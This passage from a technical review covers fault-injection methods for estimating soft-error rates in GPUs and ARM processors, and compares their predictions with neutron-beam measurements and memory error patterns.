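A beam test shows little about where in the chip an error began. In fault injection, the experimenter chooses where each fault starts, so a few thousand repetitions can show which parts of the chip or program are sensitive. But the results depend on the level at which the experimenter injects the fault, which can be anywhere from a single transistor to a number in a neural network. Lower-level injection is closer to what a particle does, but much slower.

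### Simulated chips

At the lowest level, a simulator models the circuit or its logic gates, and the experimenter adds a current spike or inverts a gate's output. This can in principle inject a fault anywhere on the chip, but GPU makers don't publish circuit descriptions of their products, and characterising even a small circuit takes weeks (Fernandes dos Santos, Rodriguez Condia and colleagues, 2021, *Revealing GPUs Vulnerabilities by Combining Register-Transfer and Software-Level Fault Injection*).

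Research on GPUs therefore usually starts one level higher, at the register-transfer level (RTL). An RTL model describes a chip as a set of flip-flops and the signals that pass between them in each clock cycle. To inject a fault, the experimenter inverts one flip-flop or signal in one cycle. This method can inject faults into the schedulers and the insides of the arithmetic units, which software cannot access. It does not model electrical effects, such as whether a pulse is strong enough to flip a bit.

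Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues used FlexGripPlus, an open RTL model of NVIDIA's old G80 design, which has no tensor cores. They ran tiny programs that each exercise one type of instruction, such as a multiplication or a branch, and injected more than 1.7 million faults into six modules, one fault per run. On a server with 12 processors, injecting the faults while running one such program took five hours for the floating-point unit and eight for the scheduler.

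Simulating faults in complete programs is impractical. On the same server, a single fault would take more than ten hours to simulate. The study called for 48,000 faults spread over eight programs, which comes to 480,000 hours, or almost 55 years. The 2022 neutron study by Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues mistakenly gives 480,000 hours as the time needed to evaluate one configuration of matrix multiplication, rather than all eight programs. With 6,000 faults per program, matrix multiplication alone would take about 60,000 hours, or nearly seven years, which is still impractical.

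Smaller chips have the same problem. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (2026) concerns a neural network on a reprogrammable chip at Belle II, a particle-physics experiment. Testing each of the design's 211,245 signals in a separate run would have taken about 488 days, even with simulations running in parallel. The researchers instead injected a new fault every 1,846 nanoseconds, or about 135 per run. Data take that long to pass through the design, so many faults should be gone before the next is injected, but a wrong output may still reflect more than one fault.

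It may be better to simulate only the part of the chip that receives the fault. Billig Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026) use RTL only for the systolic array, a grid of multipliers, and only while they inject the fault. The rest of the neural network runs as ordinary software. They report an average speed-up of 569 times over RTL simulation of the full chip, and an overhead of only 6% over injection purely in software. This works because a systolic array is regular and easy to separate from the surrounding design. A GPU's scheduler is harder to isolate because it interacts with everything.

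Microarchitecture simulators are more abstract than RTL: they reproduce a chip's memories and timing cycle by cycle, but describe the logic only by its behaviour. In *gpuFI-4*, Sartzetakis, Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos added fault injection to GPGPU-Sim, a widely used simulator of NVIDIA GPUs. Their tool flips one or more bits in the registers, the caches or the memory that threads share, which together hold 47 megabytes in one of the GPUs they model. It doesn't inject faults into the arithmetic units or the schedulers.

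ECC protects most of these memories in a data-centre GPU such as the H100, so the results describe a chip without that protection. They help a designer decide where to put ECC, but are much less useful for estimating how often a finished H100 returns a wrong result.

### Real GPUs and the model itself

A much faster approach is to run the program on a real GPU and corrupt the result of one machine instruction. NVIDIA's SASSIFI and NVBitFI both do this. SASSIFI inserts its injection code when the program is compiled, according to *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024). NVBitFI also works on libraries whose source code the experimenter doesn't have, which matters because neural networks do most of their arithmetic in such libraries.

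NVBitFI first runs the program to list the instructions it executes. It then picks one at random, runs the program again, and overwrites that instruction's result. *Reliability Assessment of Neural Networks in GPUs* (2022) lists four ways to do this: flip one bit, flip two adjacent bits, replace the result with a random value, or replace it with zero. The rest of the program runs at close to normal speed. In the 2021 study, 48,000 of these injections took 350 GPU-hours, or about 26 seconds each, compared with more than ten hours for each RTL injection.

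In exchange for this speed, the tool can reach less of the chip. It can change values that instructions write to registers, but not the state of a scheduler or a memory buffer. It also assumes that the fault has already produced a wrong result. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), which injects faults in a similar way, acknowledges that this skips all the masking in the circuit, the gates and the microarchitecture. Many real faults would have disappeared there.

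In *Probing Weaknesses in GPU Reliability Assessment*, Yang, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) compared fault injection in a simulated chip with injection in software. They tested the same 11 GPU programs with gpuFI-4, a microarchitecture simulator, which took 1,258 machine-days, and with NVBitFI, a software tool, which took ten. As expected, the share of faults that caused an error was always much lower in the simulator, but the ranking of the programs also changed. LUD, a matrix-factorisation program, looked like a top priority for protection in the NVBitFI results, but in gpuFI-4 faults almost never silently corrupted its output.

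They also tested a defence that runs each computation three times and takes a majority vote. According to the NVBitFI results, this eliminated silent errors. In the simulation, some silent errors remained, and crashes and other detected failures increased, often by enough to make the protected program more vulnerable overall. Yang and colleagues call the simulation the ground truth, which seems too generous because it can't inject faults into logic. But the disagreement shows that a result from one level may not hold at another.

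The injected values may also be unrealistic. A single flipped bit describes an upset memory cell well, but Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues found that an RTL fault in the computing logic usually left about 24 wrong bits in an instruction's result, in no clear pattern. They stored the sizes of these errors in a database and modified NVBitFI to draw from it. For YOLOv3, a network that finds objects in pictures, the share of injections that changed the output rose from 17% with single flips to 27% with the recorded errors. For LeNet, a very small network that reads handwritten digits, it rose only from 3% to 4%.

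At the highest level, faults are injected into the neural network itself. PyTorchFI and TensorFI change a weight or an activation inside the software framework that runs the model. An injection takes little more time than an ordinary inference, whereas *Thales* (Tyagi, Gan and colleagues, 2022) estimates that RTL simulation is four to five orders of magnitude slower. The method is convenient because it requires no knowledge of the chip, but according to *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, this also means it can't reflect the characteristics of GPU hardware.

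In an example from Tyagi and colleagues, flipping a bit of a weight in software changes every output that depends on that weight. In a chip, a flip-flop may hold the weight for only four multiplications before the next weight replaces it, so a flip there corrupts at most four outputs. A later calculation may load a clean copy from memory. The software model also contains nothing that corresponds to a chip's control circuits. Jia, Chung and colleagues (2026) try to combine the software and hardware views with TensorDynamic, a tool that corrupts individual tensor-core instructions while tracking what the neural network is doing.

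### What a vulnerability factor measures

The result of an injection campaign is usually a vulnerability factor. Sartzetakis and colleagues define the architectural vulnerability factor (AVF) as the probability that a bit flip in a hardware structure results in an observable error at the program's output. For a structure with *B* bits and a program that runs for *C* clock cycles,

$$\text{AVF} = \frac{1}{B\,C}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{c=1}^{C} x_{b,c}$$

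where *x* is 1 if flipping bit *b* in cycle *c* leads to an error, and 0 if it doesn't. A campaign estimates this average by dividing the number of errors by the number of injections. If 200 of 4,000 faults change the output, the estimate is 5%.

This is a conditional probability, P(error | fault). The experimenter caused all 4,000 faults, so the 5% does not measure how often faults occur. The same chip running the same program has the same factor in New York and on a mountain if the faults are of the same kind, even though many more occur on the mountain. If a part has a factor of 50% but radiation upsets it once every thousand years, it produces an error once every two thousand years.

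Even comparing two parts of one chip requires knowing how many flip-flops each part has, as well as its factor. In the RTL tests of matrix multiplication, the scheduler had a higher factor than the pipeline registers, which hold values between the steps of an instruction. But the pipeline registers have 10,949 flip-flops and the scheduler has 3,358. If all flip-flops are equally easy to upset, the pipeline registers receive 3.3 times as many faults, which could more than offset their lower factor.

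Turning the factor into a rate requires multiplying it by a fault rate from another source. Sartzetakis and colleagues take theirs from data on the manufacturing technology. Fernandes dos Santos, Carro and Rech, in *Understanding and Improving GPUs’ Reliability Combining Beam Experiments with Fault Simulation*, measured error rates for individual types of instruction in a neutron beam.

Papers define the AVF differently. In *gpuFI-4* it covers the whole path from the hardware to the program's output. In the 2021 RTL study it covers only the path to a value that software can see, and a separate "program vulnerability factor" covers the rest. Matrix multiplication has a program vulnerability factor of 95% for single flips in that study. The share of particle strikes that corrupt a matrix multiplication is lower, because most faults never reach a value that software can see.

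### How many injections are enough

The usual formula for the size of a random sample of faults comes from *Statistical Fault Injection*, a 2009 paper by Leveugle and colleagues:

$$n = \frac{N}{1 + e^2\,\dfrac{N-1}{t^2\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

Here *n* is the number of faults to inject and *N* is the number of possible faults. The margin of error is *e*, written as a fraction, so 0.01 means one percentage point. The value of *t* sets the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95% or 2.58 for 99%. The expected share of faults that cause an error is *p*. Since experimenters don't know *p* in advance, they normally use 0.5, which is the safest choice because it gives the largest sample.

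When *N* is very large, it drops out, and the margin becomes

$$e = t\,\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 4,000 injections, 95% confidence and *p* = 0.5, the margin of error is 1.96 × 0.5 / √4,000, or about 1.55 percentage points. This margin is the same for a billion possible faults as for a billion billion, which is why a few thousand injections are a common choice even for very large programs.

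A margin of 1.55 percentage points is good enough for a vulnerability factor of 30%, but less so for a small one. If the true factor is 1%, the margin for 4,000 injections shrinks to about 0.3 points, but that is still almost a third of the factor.

The formula for the margin breaks down altogether if no injection causes an error. Putting *p* = 0 into it gives a margin of zero, as if 4,000 harmless faults had proved that all faults are harmless. As with a beam test that records no errors, the 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that leaves a 5% chance of such a result:

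$$(1-p)^{4000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{4000} = 0.075\%$$

The bound from this "rule of three" is weaker than it looks, because 0.075% of the 277 million register bits in an H100 is still about 208,000 bits. Lowering the bound to one in a million would require three million injections without an error. At 26 seconds each, these would take one GPU about two and a half years.

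A sample that is large enough for the whole network can be far too small for its parts. In *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues checked this against the results of injecting every fault. They forced each bit of each weight in ResNet-20, a small image classifier, to stay at 0 and then to stay at 1. Testing all 17,174,144 faults took about 37 days. The sample-size formula gives only 16,625 faults for a margin of error of one percentage point at 99% confidence.

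But a random sample of that size puts only 27 faults in the first layer, where the worst-case margin is about 25 points. Ruospo and colleagues report an average margin of 1.57 points across the layers, which misses the target. Applying the formula to each layer separately took 307,650 injections and met the target easily. They did better still by treating each bit position in each layer as its own population and making few injections into bits that hardly change a weight. This took 207,837 injections, or 1.2% of the total. A published ranking of layers or bits is therefore reliable only if enough faults fell in each of them, even when the campaign was large.

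### Sampling what a particle would hit

The margin of error accounts for chance variation in which faults were sampled, but not for sampling from the wrong population. That possibility is the strongest reason to doubt the third premise, that the sampled faults represent the whole run. A particle hits a place on the chip at a particular moment, so a weight or instruction's chance of being hit depends on how much vulnerable hardware holds it and for how long.

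Tyagi and colleagues picture this as a grid with a row for each flip-flop and a column for each clock cycle. A radiation fault is like a pin dropped on the grid. If all flip-flops are equally sensitive, the chance of hitting a given weight is the number of cells it occupies divided by the number of cells in the grid. For a weight in one layer of a network, this comes to

$$P(\text{weight}) = \frac{\text{layer's share of running time} \times \text{weights' share of flip-flops}}{\text{number of weights in the layer}}$$

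Suppose one layer has 1,000 weights and takes 60% of the running time, while another has 100,000 weights and takes 5%. A tool that picks weights uniformly will choose the first layer about 1% of the time. But particles will hit the first layer's weights 12 times as often as the second's, so each weight in the first layer is 1,200 times as likely to be hit. The differences in real networks are smaller but still large. In YOLOv3, a weight in the first convolution layer was about 60 times as likely to receive a fault as one in the twelfth.

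To check their formula, Tyagi and colleagues simulated a 32-by-32 grid of multipliers at RTL. They tried all 2.6 billion possible faults for one small layer and random samples of faults for layers of real networks. The predicted and simulated probabilities agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.9998. This confirms the mapping from flip-flops to weights, but the simulation shares the formula's assumptions that each fault flips a single bit and that ECC protects the larger memories.

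Weighting faults by exposure and including control circuits produced a far larger loss of accuracy than the usual tools estimate. Some of that loss came from crashes rather than silent corruption, because faults in the main control flip-flops usually crash the accelerator, and a missing answer was counted as lost accuracy. A user would notice a crash, so the result isn't a rate of wrong answers.

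A uniform sample can be corrected afterwards by weighting each result by its exposure, but this works badly if a few sites have most of the weight. When Tyagi and colleagues tried it on three larger networks, the estimated accuracy was still well above 100% after several thousand samples. They got usable estimates much sooner with importance sampling, which meant choosing exposed sites and influential bits more often, then dividing each result by its probability of being chosen. A poor guess about which bits are influential makes this method slower but doesn't bias the answer.

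Sampling by instruction has a similar flaw. A result that waits 10,000 cycles in an unprotected register is exposed for 10,000 times as long as one used in the next cycle, but each counts once in a list of executed instructions. Instructions also use different hardware. In the beam tests by Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues, a V100 running almost nothing but half-precision tensor-core instructions had nine times the error rate of one running ordinary multiply-adds. A uniform draw from the instruction list doesn't give tensor-core instructions extra weight to reflect this difference.

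Harmful locations can also be rare. In the RTL study, about 16% of the pipeline registers carried control signals, and these caused the vast majority of the crashes and hangs that began in the pipeline. *ISimDL* (2023) describes the resulting tradeoff for neural networks. Random sampling can reach every fault in the chosen population, but most of its injections have no effect. An existing targeted method caused errors with about 80% of its injections but covered only about 20% of the possible faults. Such a method is good for finding weak spots, but its 80% error rate is not an estimate of a vulnerability factor, because the method deliberately targets harmful faults.

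More samples don't help if the tool can't inject faults into the harmful location. In the 2021 study, no single wrong value that Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues injected into LeNet made it misread a digit. The rule of three would give a reassuringly low bound from that result, but the bound would apply only to single wrong values, because the tool couldn't sample faults in the scheduler. A scheduler fault can corrupt a block of a matrix, and when the team injected that kind of corruption, 20% of the resulting errors changed the classification.

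## How well injection predicts what the beam measures

Researchers can combine beam experiments and fault injection to predict a program's error rate. They measure the raw error rate of each part of the chip in a beam and use injection to find what fraction of faults in that part would corrupt the program's output. They multiply the two, weight the product by how heavily the program uses the part, and add up the results for all the parts. They can then check the prediction by running the whole program on a chip in the beam, which is the most direct test available of whether injected faults resemble real ones.

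### The prediction equation

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues worked out the method for GPUs in *Demystifying GPU Reliability* (2021). Their equations amount to

$$\text{FIT}_{\text{program}} = \varphi \sum_i f_i \,\text{AVF}_i \,\text{FIT}_i \;+\; \sum_j b_j \,\text{AVF}_j \,\text{FIT}_j$$

The first sum covers the instructions the program executes. For each type of instruction *i*, such as an addition, *f* is its share of the program's instructions, AVF is the share of faults injected into its results that corrupt the output, and FIT is its error rate in the beam. The second sum covers the memories. For each memory *j*, *b* is the number of bits the program uses, and FIT is the error rate per bit. If ECC protects a memory, the team sets its AVF to zero, which removes its term from the sum.

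The factor φ corrects for how busy the GPU is:

$$\varphi = \text{occupancy} \times \text{instructions per cycle}$$

A GPU runs threads in groups of 32, called warps. Occupancy is the average number of active warps as a fraction of the number the hardware can hold. On the older GPU in the study, NVIDIA's optimised matrix multiplication has an occupancy of 0.19 and completes 4.94 instructions per cycle, so φ, the product of the two, is 0.94. For NW, a program that aligns DNA sequences, the figures are 0.08 and 0.2, so φ is 0.016. The correction therefore lowers NW's predicted rate almost 60 times as much as matrix multiplication's. This is plausible, because an idle multiplier can't corrupt a multiplication, but it is a rule of thumb, since nothing in the physics makes errors proportional to φ.

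Adding the rates works because two natural strikes almost never hit the same run. The program's length doesn't change the number of errors per hour, because a run that takes twice as long is hit by twice as many neutrons and has twice as many errors.

To measure the instruction rates, the team wrote small test programs that repeat one type of instruction, usually 100 million times per thread, and check only the final result. Injection into these programs showed that at least 70% of errors survive until that check. The team writes that it multiplies the measured rate by this share, but correcting for the errors that disappear would mean dividing by it. If the wording is accurate, some of the predictions are only about half as high as they should be.

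### Silent errors on two generations of GPU

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues tested three NVIDIA GPUs, the Kepler-generation K40 and the later Volta-generation V100 and Titan V. Their 15 programs included matrix multiplication, sorting, physics simulations and the object-detection networks YOLOv2 and YOLOv3. The beam tests took 1,224 hours, which the team equates with more than 13 million years of natural exposure, but the reported flux implies about 135 million. The team also injected more than 50,000 single-bit faults for each generation's instruction set, using SASSIFI and NVBitFI.

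Most predictions of silent corruption were within a factor of five of the measured rate, and 25 of the 38 were too low. One reason is that the test programs covered only the most common instructions, which make up more than 70% of what the programs execute, but particles can also corrupt the rest. Another is that particles hit hardware that neither injector can reach.

The published averages make the predictions look more accurate than they were, because overestimates and underestimates cancel. When a prediction was too low, the team recorded the measured rate divided by the predicted rate. When it was too high, they inverted the ratio and made it negative. Every program's ratio is therefore either at least 1 or at most −1, yet the average for the K40 without ECC was 0.5 with SASSIFI's results. The averages show whether the predictions tended to be too high or too low, but not how large a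 typical error was.

On the K40 without ECC, the measured error rate was 12 times the prediction for YOLOv2 but only a seventh of the prediction for YOLOv3. These two results average only 2.5 if the overestimate is counted as negative, but the predicted ratio between the two networks' error rates was wrong by a factor of 84. The tools may partly explain this, because neither injector worked on NVIDIA's own libraries on Kepler, so the team used vulnerability factors from Volta for both networks.

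The two largest discrepancies on the K40 were 142-fold and 167-fold. The predictions for NW and for CCL, another program that uses the GPU inefficiently, were far too low, and the team suspects that many of the errors in these programs came from the hardware that manages threads and memory. The factor φ doesn't help here, because it lowers the prediction when the arithmetic units are idle, even though the schedulers remain exposed. On the V100, the prediction for a half-precision heat simulation was 27 times too high. The team had used single-precision results for that prediction because NVBitFI couldn't inject faults into half-precision instructions.

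Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of injection tool. For the same programs on the K40, the vulnerability factors from SASSIFI and NVBitFI differed by 18% on average, and by a factor of 2.6 for CCL. The two tools work with different versions of NVIDIA's compiler, which turn the same source code into different instructions.

The comparison also can't detect an error in the beam's calibration. The rates for single instructions and for whole programs both came from neutron beams, so an error in the measured flux would raise or lower them together and leave their ratio unchanged. Good agreement supports using injection, but it doesn't show that beam rates scale correctly to natural radiation.

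In the beam tests, tensor-core instructions on the V100 had much higher error rates than ordinary ones, but each does the work of many. By counting instructions, the team estimates that a matrix multiplication is about twice as reliable on tensor cores as in ordinary instructions. ECC reduced silent corruption on the K40 by a factor of up to 21, but it also made error rates harder to predict. Without ECC, most errors come from memory, which is easy to model. The errors that remain when ECC is on come from logic, and the average measured rate on the V100 was then 10.2 times the prediction. AI data centres use GPUs with ECC, so the less accurate predictions are the ones that apply to them.

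### NVIDIA's two-level model

*Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model*, an earlier study of the K40 by NVIDIA and a Brazilian university, used a finer version of the equation:

$$\text{FIT} = s \sum_n f_n \sum_m r_{nm}\, p_{nm}$$

Here *r* is the rate at which the beam causes errors of kind *m* (one wrong bit, two, or three or more) in instruction *n*, *p* is the share of those errors that corrupt the program's output, and *s* is the number of instructions issued per cycle. To measure *r*, the engineers had to know which instruction failed and how. For integer addition, they ran a program that computed a Fibonacci series with about 45 additions and kept every intermediate result in its own register. If the last number was wrong, the program saved all the registers, so the engineers could see which addition had failed and which bits had changed.

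They then made 115,000 injections to estimate *p* for 18 programs. Leaving out either half of the method changed the results considerably. When they assumed that every wrong instruction result corrupts the output, the estimated rates for six programs rose more than tenfold. When they used injection alone, with the same fault for nearly every instruction, two of the five programs that looked most vulnerable were replaced by others.

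The engineers tested only four of the 18 programs in the beam. The predictions fell within the confidence intervals of the measured rates, but those intervals were wide. The component rates were also uncertain. For comparison instructions, the 95% interval ran from 69% below the estimate to 261% above it. The results are encouraging, but they can't show that the finer model is more accurate than the 2021 one.

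### ARM processors

Simulators of ordinary processors can reach more of the chip than the GPU injectors can. Bodmann, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Soft Error Effects on Arm Microprocessors*, used one that covers over 90% of the memory cells in two small ARM processors, the Cortex-A5 and the Cortex-A9. They also publish absolute rates. Neither chip has ECC. The team assumed that every memory cell is as easy to upset as those in the first-level cache, which gives

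$$\text{FIT} = \text{FIT}_{\text{bit}} \times \sum_i \text{AVF}_i \times \text{size}_i$$

In the A9, the beam flipped cache bits at a rate of 2.59 × 10⁻⁵ FIT per bit. The second-level cache has about 4.2 million bits, so its total rate of bit flips is about 109 FIT. Roughly 15% of those flips silently corrupt the output, which gives an error rate of 16 FIT. The first-level data cache adds about 2 FIT, bringing the total to about 18 FIT. The average rate in the beam, for programs running without an operating system, was 27 FIT.

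The team ran four programs, with and without Linux, for at least 100 beam hours per configuration, and made 176,000 injections. Ten of the 14 predictions of silent corruption were within a factor of five of the beam measurement. The other four were all for the A9, and the worst, for matrix multiplication, was 39 times too high. Chance can't explain a gap that large, although Bodmann and colleagues suggest that they recorded too few errors in the beam. At their stated flux, even the measured rate of 0.6 FIT should produce nearly 60 errors in 100 hours.

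A shorter comparison of the same chips, Bodmann, Papadimitriou and colleagues, in *Impact of Cores Integration and Operating System on ARM Processors Reliability*, reports an average difference of less than 1.2 times for silent corruption. An average this good can still hide large errors, as a study of injection in software makes clear. Bodmann, Oliveira and Rech (2021), in *Accurate FIT Rate Estimation Through High-Level Software Fault Injection*, overwrote program variables with random bits. They weighted each variable by its size, by how long the program needs it, and by its chance of being in the cache. For the A9 they obtained these rates:

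| Program | Measured FIT | Predicted FIT | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 126 | 85 | 1.5 times too low |
| Image smoothing | 115 | 30 | 3.9 times too low |
| Corner detection | 74 | 73 | accurate |
| Edge detection | 53 | 5.2 | 10 times too low |
| Fourier transform | 28 | 11 | 2.5 times too low |
| Checksum | 7.0 | 0.21 | 33 times too low |
| Matrix multiplication, 128 × 128 | 4.3 | 26 | 6 times too high |
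| Matrix multiplication, 400 × 400 | 1.7 | 70 | 43 times too high |
| Average | 51 | 38 | 1.4 times too low |

The average is close because overestimates and underestimates offset each other. The larger matrix multiplication had the lowest measured rate of the eight programs but the third-highest predicted rate. The A9 is very different from an AI accelerator, but this error still matters for AI because matrix multiplication is the main operation in a neural network. The team also compared four versions of its formula with the beam results and judged the third the best, so the average is close partly because the formula was chosen to fit those results.

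### Why the predictions miss crashes

Predictions of detected unrecoverable errors (DUEs), such as crashes and hangs, were much less accurate than those of silent corruption. In the 2021 GPU study, measured DUE rates for the K40 were on average 120 times the predictions without ECC and 629 times with it. For the V100, they were 60 times as high without ECC and 46,700 times with it.

The equation covers faults in arithmetic, loads, stores and memory. Many crashes start elsewhere, such as in a scheduler, the instruction cache or the circuits that synchronise the GPU with its host computer. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues could measure the effects of strikes on these parts in the beam, but their injectors could not inject faults into them.

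ECC widens the gap because it causes some crashes itself. When it detects two wrong bits in a word, it raises an error that may stop the program. The equation treats memory with ECC as harmless, so it predicts none of these crashes. Fernandes dos Santos, Cavagnero and colleagues (2025) ran an image classifier on a newer GPU in the ChipIR beam for *Improving Deep Neural Network Reliability via Transient-Fault-Aware Design and Training*. Turning ECC on tripled the standard network's DUE rate, and an average of 73% of the DUEs then came from ECC's response to double errors.

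The ARM chips come close to a controlled test of this explanation. The A5 is a stand-alone processor, and the simulator predicted its application crash rates to within a factor of seven. The A9 shares its chip with a second core, reprogrammable logic and many interfaces, none of which the simulator includes, and its measured crash rates were 12 to 244 times the predictions. The A9 is also a more complex processor, so the comparison isn't perfect. But its silent error rates didn't exceed the predictions by a comparable amount, which is what we would expect if the extra crashes came from outside the core.

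### A chip with a known circuit

GPU researchers have to work around hardware whose internal design they can't see. In *Trikarenos*, Rogenmoser, Wiese and colleagues (2024) used a chip they had designed themselves, a small processor for cars and spacecraft, so they could inject faults into any of its 20,921 flip-flops. The chip's three cores run the same program and vote on every output. If one core's output differs from the other two, the chip corrects that core and records a recovery.

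The team made 100,000 injections, of which 12.28% led to a recovery. A neutron beam caused 13 recoveries. Instead of predicting the beam result, they ran the calculation backwards to find how easily a particle upsets a single flip-flop:

$$\sigma_{\text{flip-flop}} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{recovery}}}{0.1228 \times 20{,}921}$$

They report a cross-section of about 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ square centimetres, close to the 1.08 × 10⁻¹⁴ they measured for a memory bit on the same chip. Dividing the 13 events directly by the neutron dose gives about 0.7 × 10⁻¹⁴, but with so few events the 95% interval covers both values. Injection and beam are therefore consistent to within a factor of two or three on this chip, whose whole circuit was available.

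The beam counts are too small to test how well injection predicts silent corruption. In the simulation, one fault gave a wrong answer for every 307 that led to a recovery. The neutron and proton beams together caused only 24 recoveries, so a wrong answer was unlikely, and Rogenmoser and colleagues saw none. They saw one crash, and the injections suggest that one or two were likely.

### A network designed to resist faults

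Engineers often use injection to decide whether a protective measure is worthwhile. In their 2025 study, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues modified an image classifier so that fewer faults would change its answer, and named the result DieHardNet. They capped the activations at six, changed the order of the layers, filtered out invalid numbers and injected faults during training.

With NVBitFI, the share of injected faults that caused a critical error fell from 10.65% to 0.10% on a ten-class image dataset, a factor of 106. On a 100-class dataset it fell from 10.53% to 1.80%, a factor of about six. Critical errors fell less under the beam, by a factor of 3.5 on a Pascal GPU and, on an Ampere GPU, by 1.2 without ECC and 2.7 with it.

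The figure of 106 is uncertain because 0.10% of 2,000 injections is only two errors. But even the upper end of the 95% interval, about seven errors, would still mean a 30-fold improvement. A better explanation is that the injections changed only the results of floating-point instructions, which the modifications protect well, while particles can strike anywhere.

Injection also doesn't account for any extra hardware that a defence uses. On the Ampere GPU without ECC, the filter for invalid numbers increased register use by 16%, and the rate of harmless silent errors rose by 35%. If a defence exposes more hardware to particles, the error rate may fall by a smaller proportion than the vulnerability factor.

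### Comparisons since Volta

Kepler and Volta are several generations old. NVIDIA has since introduced the Ampere, Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations for data centres, and the newest GPU in these comparisons is the RTX A2000, an Ampere workstation card. In *Assessing the Impact of Compiler Optimizations on GPUs Reliability*, Fernandes dos Santos, Carro and colleagues (2024) used Kepler for their beam check. They found that optimising matrix multiplication raised its error rate, but the optimised version produced more correct results between errors because it ran faster.

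Recent work on language models depends on injection. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* explains that detailed simulation is limited to old GPUs. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) injects faults only into half-precision tensor-core instructions, at rates above those reported for large training systems. The paper describes these injections as stress tests, so the results do not estimate how often corruption occurs. The older comparisons also do not show how accurate injection is for a language model on a current GPU.

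### What a factor of five permits

A factor-of-five uncertainty in an absolute rate is tolerable if only the order of magnitude matters. If the combined method predicts 100 FIT for a GPU, the true rate might be anywhere from 20 to 500 FIT. Across 10,000 such GPUs, that is one silent error every 8 to 208 days. An operator would learn that radiation won't corrupt results every hour, but not whether to expect eleven errors or none in a three-month training run.

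Whether ranking programs or designs is a safer use of injection, as is often said, depends on what they have in common. If two predictions can each be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, their ratio can be wrong by a factor of 25. Real differences are often smaller. On the A5 without an operating system, for example, the highest silent error rate was only seven times the lowest. The predictions for YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, and for matrix multiplication on the A9, show how wrong a comparison between different programs can be.

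Injection is more reliable for comparing two versions of the same program on the same chip, because much of its error is likely to affect both versions equally. It correctly predicted that DieHardNet would do better than the standard network in the beam, but not by how much. Injection is therefore useful for choosing which defences to test in a beam, but a claim that a defence cuts errors a hundredfold needs a beam test.

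Calculating a frequency also requires absolute values for the equation's component rates, which the GPU studies don't publish, even for the K40 and the V100.

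## When one particle corrupts many values

Most injection campaigns flip one bit per run, which assumes that a particle corrupts only one bit. Beam tests often show more damage. The term for this, "multiple error", has three different meanings in published papers.

One particle can flip several neighbouring memory cells, which is called a multi-cell upset. It counts as a multi-bit upset only if at least two of the flipped cells belong to the same word. A particle can also flip a single bit in a circuit that many calculations share, such as a scheduler, corrupting dozens of results. Separate particles can also cause errors in unrelated parts of the chip during the same run.

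Under natural radiation, two wrong bits in the same word nearly always come from a single particle. The H100's registers hold about 4.3 million 64-bit words, so after one particle flips a bit in a word, the next particle to upset a register has about a one in 4.3 million chance of hitting the same word. By then, the program will almost certainly have overwritten the first error.

In a beam, it is harder to tell whether one particle or several caused a group of flips, because memory tests usually read back all the flips from an exposure at once. Gomi and colleagues point out that two particles hitting neighbouring cells during the same exposure can be mistaken for one multi-cell upset, and that one particle flipping cells far apart can be mistaken for two separate upsets. They built an SRAM chip that checks all its words in as little as 125 nanoseconds and records the time of each error, while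 detectors in the beam record when and where each proton passes. Their validation run recorded only six errors, which is enough to show that the method works but too few to estimate how common either mistake is.

### Spreading a word across the chip

ECC usually repairs one wrong bit per word, so designers try to keep the bits of a word apart, which is called interleaving. In a four-way version, a row of memory cells holds the first bit of words A, B, C and D, then the second bit of each, and so on. If a particle flips three neighbouring cells, three words have one wrong bit each, and ECC repairs all of them.

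Without interleaving, the same particle could leave three wrong bits in word A. The check bits can then match the pattern for a single wrong bit elsewhere in the word. The memory mistakenly flips that correct bit and delivers the word with four wrong bits and no error message.

Interleaving fails if the damage is wider than the spacing. In the row above, five neighbouring flips would put two wrong bits into one word, which ECC can detect but not repair. Interleaving may also fail if the particle hits a circuit that serves a whole row, such as the decoder that selects which cells to read, because many bits of the same word may then be wrong. Gupta and colleagues give interleaving as one reason for NVIDIA's beam tests, in which engineers map every failing bit to find the failure rate of SRAM with interleaved cells. The engineers use the measured rates to decide how much ECC a design needs.

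Some servers spread each word over several memory chips, so the data survive even if one chip fails completely. This is much harder for a GPU because it fetches each block of data from a single memory device.

### Error patterns in GPU memory

The best data on such patterns in an AI chip's main memory come from *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* (2021). Sullivan, Saxena and colleagues put a V100 GPU in a neutron beam to study its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the processor. The table sorts the errors by where the wrong bits were within one access, a 32-byte block that the GPU fetches at once.

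| Wrong bits within one access | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| One bit | 74.0% |
| Two or more bits in the same byte | 22.6% |
| Two or more bits sent over the same pin | 0.2% |
| Two or three bits elsewhere | 0.1% |
| More than three bits, all sent in one step | 0.9% |
| More than three bits, sent in several steps | 2.2% |

About a quarter of the errors involved more than one wrong bit, and most of these stayed within a single byte. Two flips landing at random in a 32-byte block would share a byte less than 3% of the time, so chance can't explain this pattern. In the beam, errors within one byte were about 160 times as common as two or three scattered wrong bits. Sullivan and colleagues attribute the clustering to the physical structure of the memory.

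ECC that repairs only one bit per word can't repair these clusters, and it may miss errors of three or more bits. Sullivan and colleagues therefore designed codes around the observed patterns. They estimate that these codes, which need no more check bits than the usual one, reduce the risk of silent corruption by up to five orders of magnitude and the number of uncorrectable errors by a factor of up to 7.87. Testing the usual code only against random single flips would not have shown the need for these new codes.

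The team also traced intermittent errors to memory cells that the intense beam had damaged. These were not soft errors, and counting them would overstate the natural error rate. The team described how to filter them out.

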